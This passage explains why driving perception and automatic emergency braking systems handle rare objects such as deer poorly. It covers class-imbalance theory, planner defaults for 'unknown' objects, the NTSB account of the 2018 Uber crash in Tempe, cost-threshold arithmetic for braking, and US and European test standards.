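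Importance here means weight in the training loss. Unless engineers give deer extra weight, the loss treats a deer as no more important than a traffic cone, even though a deer could come through the windscreen.

It is unclear how far these toy results apply to large networks. Elhage and colleagues saw sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, storing it in shared space and giving it its own direction. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) divided the toy network into specialised parts and found that those boundaries disappeared as the number of parts grew. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, argues that tests on trained networks would be stronger if researchers already knew which features a network contained, and warns that even random directions can be given convincing descriptions. The toy models make it plausible that a small network would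 drop deer as a feature, but they cannot show whether a particular car's network has done so.

### Absent from the network, or ignored by its output?

A detector can give a deer and a stroller the same scores even when a hidden layer responds differently to them, if the last layer does not use that difference. The scores alone therefore do not show whether the detector has learned a distinct representation of the deer.

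A network's last hidden layer can hold information about deer that doesn't affect its output. If that layer has 512 numbers and the network has 20 classes, the scores depend on at most 20 directions in the layer. Differences along the other 492 or more directions don't change any score. If the layer does distinguish deer from other obstacles, engineers may need to train only a new output layer, perhaps with a modest number of deer pictures. Otherwise, they have to retrain the deeper layers too.

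To test whether a hidden layer contains information about deer, researchers usually freeze the network, record the layer's activity for pictures with and without deer, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the recordings. If the probe can pick out deer in new pictures, the layer contains the information, although the network may not use it. Testing on new pictures is essential because a probe given 512 numbers per picture can separate 50 deer from 50 other objects in its training set by chance.

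A failed probe is harder to interpret because most probes are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, and some superposed features can be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026). Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each pattern of activity as a combination of a few directions. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), which tested it on toy models with known features, the autoencoder's units matched those features more closely than the models' own neurons did, but it could not recover features that the models had not represented.

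There is encouraging but indirect evidence that the hidden layers of real networks retain more than the output shows. Hong and Ling cite studies in which researchers fully trained a network, replaced its last layer and then taught it new classes from a few examples. This works only if the hidden layers already separate the new classes to some extent, without having had labels for them. They also cite a study that found no neural collapse in test pictures from three standard collections. The features of new pictures in the same class therefore stay somewhat distinct, even when those of the training pictures have nearly merged.

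When the imbalance is severe, minority collapse in Hong and Ling's model merges the features of the rare classes as well as their output vectors. The study of test pictures found that neural collapse begins a few layers before the last one, so replacing only the final layer may not undo it. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, find a milder effect when they assume that features cannot be negative, as in many real networks. In their model, the average features of different classes stay at right angles to each other despite the imbalance, unless a class has fewer examples than a certain threshold, in which case it becomes indistinguishable from others.

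Self-supervised pretraining should make a network more likely to keep objects separate internally even when it gives them the same label. The network first learns from unlabelled pictures, for example by matching two altered copies of the same photograph, and engineers add the driving classes afterwards. The first stage doesn't use these classes, so it doesn't train the network to discard differences that the labels ignore, such as the difference between a deer and a stroller.

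Yet pretraining doesn't make deer more common in the pictures. Contrastive learning, a family of methods that pull matching examples together and push others apart, can also suffer minority collapse. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that, in the case it studies, collapse is certain under one widely used loss if a single class makes up at least 92.92% of the data. The proof assumes an idealised setting, so the figure is not a safety limit for road footage. Pretraining on a broader collection with many wildlife photographs would address the shortage more directly.

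The SearchAD searches for deer are a rough test of how networks pretrained on pictures and captions represent deer, since a search succeeds only if the network distinguishes deer from other things. The better scores are consistent with some of these networks having a usable representation of deer, but the test probably contained too few deer to be sure. None of the studies in this section probed a car's own network for deer, and a wrong or missing label doesn't show whether the network's hidden layers distinguish deer from other things.

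### Making rare examples count for more

If the average loss neglects deer, an obvious reply is to change the average. Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples so that they count for more. In its fullest form, the software averages within each class first and then across the *K* classes:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} L_i$$

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* that minimising this class-by-class average restores the regular arrangement of neural collapse, however unequal the class sizes, provided that each class has at least one example. They checked this by training two kinds of network on CIFAR pictures, with up to 100 times as many examples in the largest class as in the smallest. For ten classes at the highest imbalance, a ResNet trained with the ordinary average had cosines between classes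 ranging from about −0.3 to 0.1. With the class-by-class average, all were close to the ideal −0.11.

Those measurements describe how well the network separates its training pictures, which is easier than recognising a deer it has never seen. Weighting the classes equally also makes each picture of a rare object very influential. In a dataset with 200,000 cars and 50 deer, each deer would count as much as 4,000 cars, and so would each fence post mislabelled as a deer.

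Giving rare classes more weight in training can also cause false alarms. Suppose the labelled objects include 1,000 posts for every deer, and a deer is ten times as likely as a post to produce a certain blurred shape at dusk. A well-calibrated network trained on the ordinary average loss gives "deer" a probability of about 1%. If the loss is weighted so that deer and posts count equally in total, the network gives about 91%, although 99 out of 100 such shapes would be posts on roads with the same proportions. Slowing down may still be worthwhile, because hitting a deer is much worse than slowing for a post, but engineers then have to treat the output as a weighted warning and not as the probability that a deer is there.

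Resampling has a similar effect. In its simplest form, oversampling, the software shows the network each rare picture many times. Fang and colleagues tried it on FashionMNIST, with 6,000 pictures in each common class and six in each rare one. They repeated the rare pictures 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and reported the best result:

| Network | Common classes (out of 10) | Accuracy on rare classes, no oversampling | With the best oversampling |
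|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0% | 30.5% |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 34.3% | 53.5% |
| ResNet18 | 7 | 5.5% | 8.1% |

In these tests, accuracy over all ten classes rose along with accuracy on the rare ones. Repeating the rare-class pictures 1,000 times, enough to make the classes equal in size, never gave the best result, probably because the network memorises the six pictures. Repetition gives those pictures more weight in training, but it doesn't show the network how other examples of the class might look.

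Engineers can also change the optimiser, the rule that turns the computed pushes into changes in the weights. A popular optimiser called Adam scales its step for each weight according to the size of recent pushes on that weight, so a weight with consistently small pushes still moves at a reasonable speed. In Kunstner and colleagues' experiment with barcoded digits, Adam made progress on both the rare and common halves of the data. They also trained a ResNet on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Adam and ordinary gradient descent did about equally well when the classes were of similar size, but gradient descent fell behind when a few classes were much more common than the rest.

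They also compared the two approaches mathematically, using a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the direction of each push, not its size. In a single-layer setting much like the one-unit-per-class case above, the loss under gradient descent falls in proportion to 1/(*pt*), where *p* is the class's frequency and *t* is training time. A class that is 10,000 times rarer therefore takes 10,000 times as long to reach a given low loss. Under the simplified rule, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency.

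The delay of 345,000τ is therefore a property of plain gradient descent, and a developer who uses Adam may avoid most of it. But Kunstner and colleagues mainly measured how well networks fit their training data, and a network that fits five pictures of deer perfectly can still fail on a new one.

None of these methods helps with a class that has no examples. Li and colleagues worked out that if engineers add such classes to the list anyway, all the empty classes end up with the same output vector, and training pushes their scores ever further below those of the known classes, because they are never the right answer. A network with "deer" on its list but no deer in its training pictures learns never to output "deer". Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which such placeholder classes helped networks recognise that an object was unknown. But placeholders that share one output vector act as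 a single catch-all class, even if one is named "deer" and another "carriage".

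## What does the car do with an object it can only call "other"?

Besides knowing an object's position, a planner has to estimate where the object will go, how much room to leave beside it and how much harm a collision would do. In a modular system these estimates depend largely on the class label, so an object in a catch-all class gets whatever defaults the engineers chose.

### What the planner takes from a label

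Driving systems usually predict an object's path by starting from a goal typical of its class. A prediction module on ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, chooses a routine for each object by its type. It assumes that vehicles will follow the lane, either turning or going straight, and that pedestrians will keep their current velocity, with some variation for their possible intentions. For cyclists, it combines the two approaches. The module lists no routine for an object of unknown type.

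The open-source driving system Autoware includes a forecaster that learns from data. The software publishes forecasts only for the classes that engineers list. The options include "unknown" but not "animal", so a deer labelled "unknown" gets a forecast only if engineers have listed "unknown".

Passing distance depends on the label too. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* plans a path around things that have stopped. It draws a rectangle around each object, slightly larger than the object itself, and keeps a minimum distance from that rectangle, plus an extra distance where there is room. These are the default settings in metres:

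| Setting | Car stopped in traffic | Parked car | Unknown object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer between object and rectangle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Minimum distance from rectangle | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Extra distance where there is room | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Parked cars get more room because somebody may open a door or step out. Counting the buffer, the planned path must stay at least 0.7 metres from a car stopped in traffic, but it may overlap the edge of an unknown object by up to 0.1 metres. Where there is plenty of space, the distances are 1 metre for the stopped car and 0.6 metres for the unknown object.

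A likely reason is that "unknown" detections include many overhanging bushes and sensor errors, and a car that had to clear them all would often get stuck. A separate module can still stop the car for obstacles near its path, so the overlap doesn't mean that the car will drive into things. Labels also affect stopping, because Autoware's stopping module responds only to object types that the settings mark for stopping, and it has a separate sideways distance for unknown objects. It cancels the stop if the car would have to brake harder than a set limit. At crosswalks, Autoware has a switch for each class, including "unknown", that determines whether the car stops for those objects.

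Third, a planner can use a label to estimate how much harm a collision would do. Suppose that 98 of every 100 objects labelled "other" are bags and leaves, and that hitting one of the remaining two does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary hard stop. Driving on is then about as harmful, on average, as stopping, so the label doesn't help the planner choose, although the right label would make each case easy. Harm estimates can also be wrong for ordinary objects. Waymo recalled its software in 2024 after a car hit a utility pole that the software had given a low damage score.

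### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system and an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed timeline.

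Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, then used the goal and the object's earlier positions to generate possible paths. It assigned "other" objects no goal, assumed they were static, and treated them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

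A second rule made this worse. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history, as if the object had just appeared. In the timeline below, "left lane" means the through lane to the left of the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later classes) | Static |
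| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the software tracked her until the crash. But it never labelled her a pedestrian, and until 1.5 seconds before impact every forecast put her outside the car's lane. When the label held steady for a moment, the software still gave her the wrong goal, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow it, and she was walking across. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner produced a path that passed her on the right. That would have worked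 for a static object, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the path was no longer usable.

### What her movement alone would have predicted

The positions in the report allow a rough check of how a much simpler forecast would have done. When the radar first detected her, Herzberg was about 3.0 metres from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left lane, which, going by the road and lane widths, began about 6.0 metres from the kerb. She had therefore covered 3.0 metres in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walking speed of 1.76 metres per second. If she kept going straight at that speed, her distance from the kerb at the time of impact would be

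$$6.0 + 1.76 \times 3.9 \approx 12.9 \text{ metres}$$

The car's lane ran from about 10.2 to 14.3 metres, so this forecast places her in front of the car. In the forecast, she enters the lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software recorded her as partly in the car's path. The first position is approximate, but an error of 0.3 metres would move the forecast position by only about 0.7 metres, and it would still be inside the lane.

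The car also had time to act on such a forecast. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so the planner could have waited another 1.6 seconds before braking.

This calculation was made in hindsight, and live tracking data are noisier. Extrapolation also causes false alarms in everyday traffic, since it predicts a collision with people who walk briskly towards the kerb and then stop. It would not help with the deer standing beside the lane in the earlier example, because the deer's past positions are all the same. A planner can predict that the deer might leap only if it uses information other than the deer's recent movement.

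### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking beyond the software's limits. The software then held back the brakes for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve hard unnecessarily, a problem that automatic emergency braking shares. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software gave her no alert to do so.

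When that second was up, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow maximum braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), having slowed from about 45 mph only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

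The one-second suppression of braking made a large difference. If the brakes had reached 7 metres per second squared immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have arrived where it hit Herzberg at under 30 km/h and slightly later, giving her a little more time to get clear.

Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and there was no rule for choosing between the two systems' brake commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations on Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

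### The repairs, and what the rerun tested

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with new software. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes the changes. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and used them in every forecast. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, let the braking force build up four times as fast and left Volvo's emergency braking on. According to the main report, the software could now assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

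Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. This version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It began braking more than four seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

The rerun is good evidence that better software could have handled the situation with the same sensors. It is weaker evidence for any single repair, because the new version contained other changes. The new version also classified her correctly, so the rerun doesn't show what the repaired software would have done if it had kept classifying her as "other". Uber also told the NTSB that removing the suppression had not led to more false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its result is weak evidence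 about false alarms at 45 mph on a busier road.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. Her last long glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. In a test at the same spot four nights later, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres away.

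The investigators also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. They attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and seldom reviewed videos of its operators. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

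A design that treated "other" objects as static and held back the brakes might have been tolerable in a test car with an alert supervisor. Uber relied on its supervisor but did little to make sure she was alert.

Tempe is an imperfect example of a rare hazard. Pedestrians are among the most common classes in driving data, and people often crossed this route away from crosswalks. Operators told the investigators that they met such people routinely, and Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The design did not include crossing there as a pedestrian's goal, but the news account cited earlier slightly overstates this when it says that the car had no programming for jaywalkers. If the software had consistently labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might have predicted her crossing from her measured velocity, but the unstable label prevented this. The same two rules would have applied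 to a deer or a horse-drawn carriage, and the software would have had no correct class for either.

### How current systems forecast unnamed objects

Schischka, Gosala and colleagues (2026) write in *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* that existing forecasting methods typically assume a fixed set of classes and high-quality perception. Some software also still assumes that pedestrians obey signals. By default, Autoware makes no forecast for pedestrians near a red pedestrian light, according to its documentation on ROS Index, which has a changelog that runs to September 2026. Another part of the software may still stop the car for them, but the forecast omits anyone who crosses on red, much as Uber's goals did not cover a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

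Schischka and colleagues' remedy is a network that predicts paths directly from camera images and learns new classes one after another. Such networks tend to forget old classes while learning new ones, so theirs generates its own training forecasts for the classes it has already learned. The method then matches these forecasts with object outlines from a separate model not restricted to a fixed list. This would make it easier to add "deer" to a car's software after engineers have noticed that deer are a problem, but it helps less the first time a car encounters something nobody has thought of adding.

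Other researchers predict motion without classifying objects. In this approach, called class-agnostic motion prediction, the software typically divides the ground into small cells and estimates how far whatever is in each cell will move, so it can forecast a walking deer's movement without recognizing it as a deer. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) aims to reduce the need for human labels in training. This kind of forecaster cannot lose an object's history because its label changes, but it can if tracking fails and the same object appears to be a new one. A review, *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025), describes a tracker that greatly reduced such identity switches but produced many false detections in complex scenes. The review also finds that methods for tracking objects of unknown class still depend heavily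 on accurate initial detection and struggle when something hides the object.

The most relevant work on predicting the movement of a deer that is still standing may come from outside driving. *Forecasting Motion in the Wild* (2026) trains a network on the movements of mammals, using a new set of 300 hours of annotated video. The network tracks many points on an animal's body for a short time and generates several possible continuations, without a model of the particular species. It could in principle learn that a motionless animal sometimes bolts, which neither an "other" label nor a straight line through past positions conveys. A car would have much less visual detail to use, since a deer 80 metres away at dusk covers few pixels and offers few points to track.

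## Why does automatic emergency braking respond to so few kinds of object?

Most drivers who meet a deer have automatic emergency braking (AEB) rather than an automated planner to help them. AEB acts only when a collision is a second or two away. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 20 carmakers have now fulfilled a pledge to fit AEB to at least 95% of their new cars, SUVs, pickups and vans in the United States. Many of these systems brake for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists but not for animals. Two likely reasons are that braking for a rare class of object causes many false activations for each collision it prevents, and that the main official tests don't include animals.

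### From sensor reading to brakes

AEB software continually estimates the time to collision. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the rulebook of a European programme that rates new cars for safety, defines this as the time left before the car strikes the target if both keep their present speed. For a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, a car travelling at speed *v* has *d*/*v* seconds left. If its brakes slow it at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so it can avoid the obstacle only if it starts braking while

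$$\frac{d}{v} \ge \frac{v}{2a}$$

To stop before impact, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared must start braking 1 second before the predicted collision at 50 km/h and 2 seconds before it at 100 km/h. Faster cars must therefore brake on an earlier and less certain prediction, because in two seconds the driver may steer around the obstacle or the deer may run off the road.

The software usually also needs to recognise what is ahead. According to Toyota's manual for the RAV4, the system can detect vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, which it identifies by features such as size, profile and motion. A deer does not have the profile of a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.

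Radar is little help in detecting a deer that is standing still. It measures how fast each reflecting surface approaches, and everything stationary straight ahead approaches at the car's own speed, whether it is a deer, a parked car or a metal plate in the road. Many car radars also measure height poorly and can confuse an overhead sign with an obstacle in the lane. To avoid braking for signs, engineers often have the software ignore stationary radar echoes unless the camera recognises a vehicle or a person in the same place. If the camera doesn't recognise the deer, the software may discard its radar echo.

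Engineers can also require several camera frames, or two kinds of sensor, to agree before the car brakes. This removes many errors but takes time, and at 100 km/h a car covers 14 metres in half a second. Uber's one-second suppression of braking in Tempe was an extreme example of this trade-off. Some errors remain. According to Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist*, the system may detect a vehicle or pedestrian outside the lane on a curved road and brake unnecessarily.

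### How sure should the software be?

Suppose the software gives a probability *p* that a hazard is real. Let *C*<sub>miss</sub> be the harm done by not braking for a real hazard, and *C*<sub>false</sub> the harm done by a false activation, which may cause a rear-end collision. If the car brakes, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>false</sub>. If it doesn't, the expected harm is *pC*<sub>miss</sub>. Braking is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which gives

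$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false activation, the system should brake when the probability of a real hazard exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Because deer are rare, the estimated probability that one is present may stay below even this threshold.

In an invented example, a car gets 10,000 ambiguous readings per million kilometres from shadows, bushes, signs and the like. Its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, which makes 100 false flags, and it catches 90% of real hazards. If the car meets one deer in its path over that distance, the probability that a given flag is a deer is

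$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 100} \approx 0.9\%$$

This probability is just below the threshold, so the car should not brake. Braking every time the detector flags a deer would cause 100 false activations and prevent only as much harm as 90 of them cause. If there were 100 pedestrians instead of one deer, and the detector were equally good, the probability would be 90/(90 + 100), or 47%, and the car should brake.

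The result for deer is so close to the threshold that small changes can reverse it:

| Change to the example | Probability that a flag is a deer | Threshold | Should the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89% | 0.99% | No |
| Detector catches every deer | 0.99% | 0.99% | Makes no difference |
| Half as many false flags | 1.77% | 0.99% | Yes |
| Three times as many deer | 2.63% | 0.99% | Yes |
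| A miss costs 200 times a false activation | 0.89% | 0.50% | Yes |
| Braking prevents only half the harm | 0.89% | 1.96% | No |

Catching the last 10% of deer would barely raise the probability that a flag is correct, because false flags far outnumber deer. Cutting the false flags would help more, and an engineer could do this by requiring a second sensor to agree. If the second sensor confirms 90% of the deer and only 10% of the false flags, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the probability rises to 7.5%, although the car now misses 19% of the deer instead of 10%.

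The row with three times as many deer is realistic for some times and places, such as November or West Virginia, going by the insurance claims described earlier. A car could use its clock and map to require less evidence before braking on a wooded road in November.

The threshold also depends on the driver. If an attentive driver would have braked in time for half the deer, AEB can prevent only half as much harm, but its false activations do just as much damage. A robotaxi has no driver to brake, so it should brake on weaker evidence.

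Warning the driver requires less certainty than braking. If a false warning does a tenth of the harm of a false activation, and a correct warning prevents half the harm of a miss, the threshold for warning falls to 0.2%. The car in the example should then warn its driver about the possible deer, even though it shouldn't brake.

The example shows why a detector that works well for pedestrians may not be worth using to brake for deer. It can't show that any particular system is right to ignore deer, because carmakers don't generally publish the rates this calculation needs.

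### Stopping from 100 km/h

Even a system that brakes for deer has to detect them far enough away to stop in time. A car at 100 km/h moves at 27.8 metres per second. If its software and brakes take half a second to respond and it then slows at 7 metres per second squared, it travels 14 metres before braking begins and another 55 before it stops, for a total of 69 metres. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, the total is 91 metres.

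This is what happens on the dry road when a deer is standing in the lane:

| Distance at which the car detects the deer | Speed at impact, starting from 100 km/h | Highest speed from which it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 84 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 60 metres | 40 km/h | 92 km/h |
| 100 metres | No impact | 123 km/h |

At night, an ordinary camera could plausibly detect an animal at 60 metres with low-beam headlights and 100 metres with high beams, though a brown animal against dark trees may not be visible until the car is closer. Slowing from 100 to 40 km/h before impact would still remove 84% of the car's kinetic energy.

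AEB can do very little about a deer that leaps into the lane at the last moment. If the deer lands 20 metres ahead, the car hits it at about 94 km/h. Slowing in advance for a deer on the shoulder would help much more, but most AEB systems don't predict how animals will move.

### What the US standard tests

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets minimum performance for AEB in new US cars. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued it in 2024. The standard defines AEB as a system that detects an imminent collision with "vehicles, objects, and road users". But the tests in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* use only a dummy car and pedestrian mannequins, and the car must warn the driver and then avoid any contact:

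| Target | Speed of the tested car, without help from the driver | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h | Day |
| Car ahead at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | Day |
| Car ahead that brakes | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Day, with one version also in the dark |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
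| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

Further tests with a dummy car run at up to 100 km/h, and in these the driver also brakes, but not hard enough. The standard does not require a response to animals, cyclists or fallen loads. Even a car that treated deer exactly like pedestrians could meet the standard without braking for deer at country-road speeds, because pedestrian braking has to work only below 73 km/h.

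The standard tests for false activations in two ways, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate 25 millimetres thick, of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. In each trial, automatic braking may add at most 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

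These are sensible tests for false braking, since a flat steel plate can give a strong stationary radar echo. But each approach begins five seconds before the obstacle, which is 111 metres at this speed, so running each trial once with the driver braking and once without covers less than half a kilometre. If the car in the earlier example braked for every deer flag, it would brake falsely once per 10,000 kilometres and would probably pass. The trials can therefore detect two known faults, but they can't measure how often a car brakes falsely in everyday traffic.

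The dispute over the standard centres on that everyday rate. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reports that carmakers and suppliers argued the high test speeds would lead to more false activations and new rear-end collisions. Their argument fits the arithmetic of time to collision, but they also have an interest in an easier test. NHTSA made small corrections and refused the other requests, according to Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration then left carmakers uncertain about the standard.

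On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. One reason, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

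Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, called the proposal an "unnecessary delay" on the same day. In the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), president Cathy Chase argued that the 2024 rule had given the industry more than five years to comply, three of which remained, and that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. She also said the delay seemed inconsistent with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of automated cars, which rely on automatic braking.

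The voluntary pledge required very little, so the 90% figure doesn't show that the industry is nearly ready. According to IIHS, a system could qualify by taking 10 mph off the car's speed in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph. The new standard requires the car to avoid the collision, at much higher speeds. NHTSA's preliminary results support its claim that current cars fall short, but they are weaker evidence of what carmakers could achieve by 2029 if the deadline stayed.

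For deer, the data NHTSA has asked for matter more than the dates. With reliable rates of false activation, regulators could judge whether braking for animals is worthwhile. They can't judge that from the invented figures above.

### What other tests reward

Euro NCAP's current protocol, version 1.2 from July 2026, covers more situations than the US standard, but none of its 21 types of collision involves an animal. The targets represent a car, an adult, a child, a cyclist and a motorcyclist. Vehicles cross at junctions, turn across the tested car's path or approach head-on.

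The protocol also includes robustness layers, which vary the standard scenarios by changing conditions such as speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstructed views and glare (Euro NCAP, *Verification conditions for robustness layers*, 2026). This makes it harder for a carmaker to do well by tuning a system to one exact set-up. But the variations concern the conditions around the target, so a system can do well in all of them without responding to anything outside the five kinds of target.

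IIHS has evidence that systems that do well with a standard target can do worse with others. It tested five cars with its highest rating for avoiding collisions with other vehicles. They were much less likely to warn of a collision with certain large vehicles or a motorcycle target than with the standard dummy car, according to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*. Crash records show a similar but smaller gap. In an IIHS study of more than 160,000 crashes, described by Heavy Duty Trucking, front crash prevention reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, with motorcycles by 41% and with medium or heavy trucks by 38%.

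Some protection clearly carries over to objects outside the tests, since these systems prevented many crashes with trucks and motorcycles before IIHS tested for them. But a truck is much more like a car than a deer is.

*Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, from IIHS, reports that carmakers have improved their systems since 2024, when IIHS introduced a harder test that includes a motorcycle and a semitrailer. It also reports that the worst-rated cars still hit the motorcycle at 31 mph, the slowest speed in the test. Adding an animal target to the test might bring similar progress for deer, but only if detectors can recognise deer without too many false activations.

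### Cars that claim to detect animals

Volvo has sold cars with Large Animal Detection since 2016, according to GearJunkie. Volvo's *Animal Detection*, an earlier account of the feature's development, describes a radar combined with an infrared camera that could detect objects in the dark. Engineers filmed moose, red deer, fallow deer and horses to develop the system.

According to Volvo's owner's manual page *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, the feature can "in some cases" alert the driver to an animal and help with braking. It works best when the animal is standing or moving slowly and has clear body contours. Another version of the manual adds that the system needs to see the animal straight from the side, with no part of its body hidden from the camera, so it wouldn't detect a deer facing the car from behind a bush. In the dark, the headlights must also be shining on the animal.

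World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) reports that the software in Volvo's prototypes was designed with moose in mind and struggled to detect kangaroos in Australia, where the animals are involved in about 20,000 accidents a year. In Just Auto's *Saving Skippy*, David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, explains that the software used the road surface as a reference for distance, so a kangaroo seemed farther away in mid-hop and closer when it landed.

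Simple geometry shows how large this error could be. A camera can estimate an object's distance by finding where its lowest point seems to touch the road. If the camera is at height *H*, the animal is at distance *d* and its feet are at height *h* above a flat road, the estimate is

$$d_{\text{est}} = d\,\frac{H}{H-h}$$

If a system estimates distance from a camera image by assuming that an animal's feet are on the ground, it will place a jumping kangaroo too far away. With the camera 1.3 metres up and the kangaroo 40 metres away with its feet half a metre in the air, the estimate is 65 metres. When the kangaroo lands, it seems to jump 25 metres towards the car. A leaping deer could cause the same error, although radar and lidar measure distance directly and could correct it. Volvo expected to solve the problem, and the reports were about prototypes in 2017, so they are poor evidence about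 its cars today.

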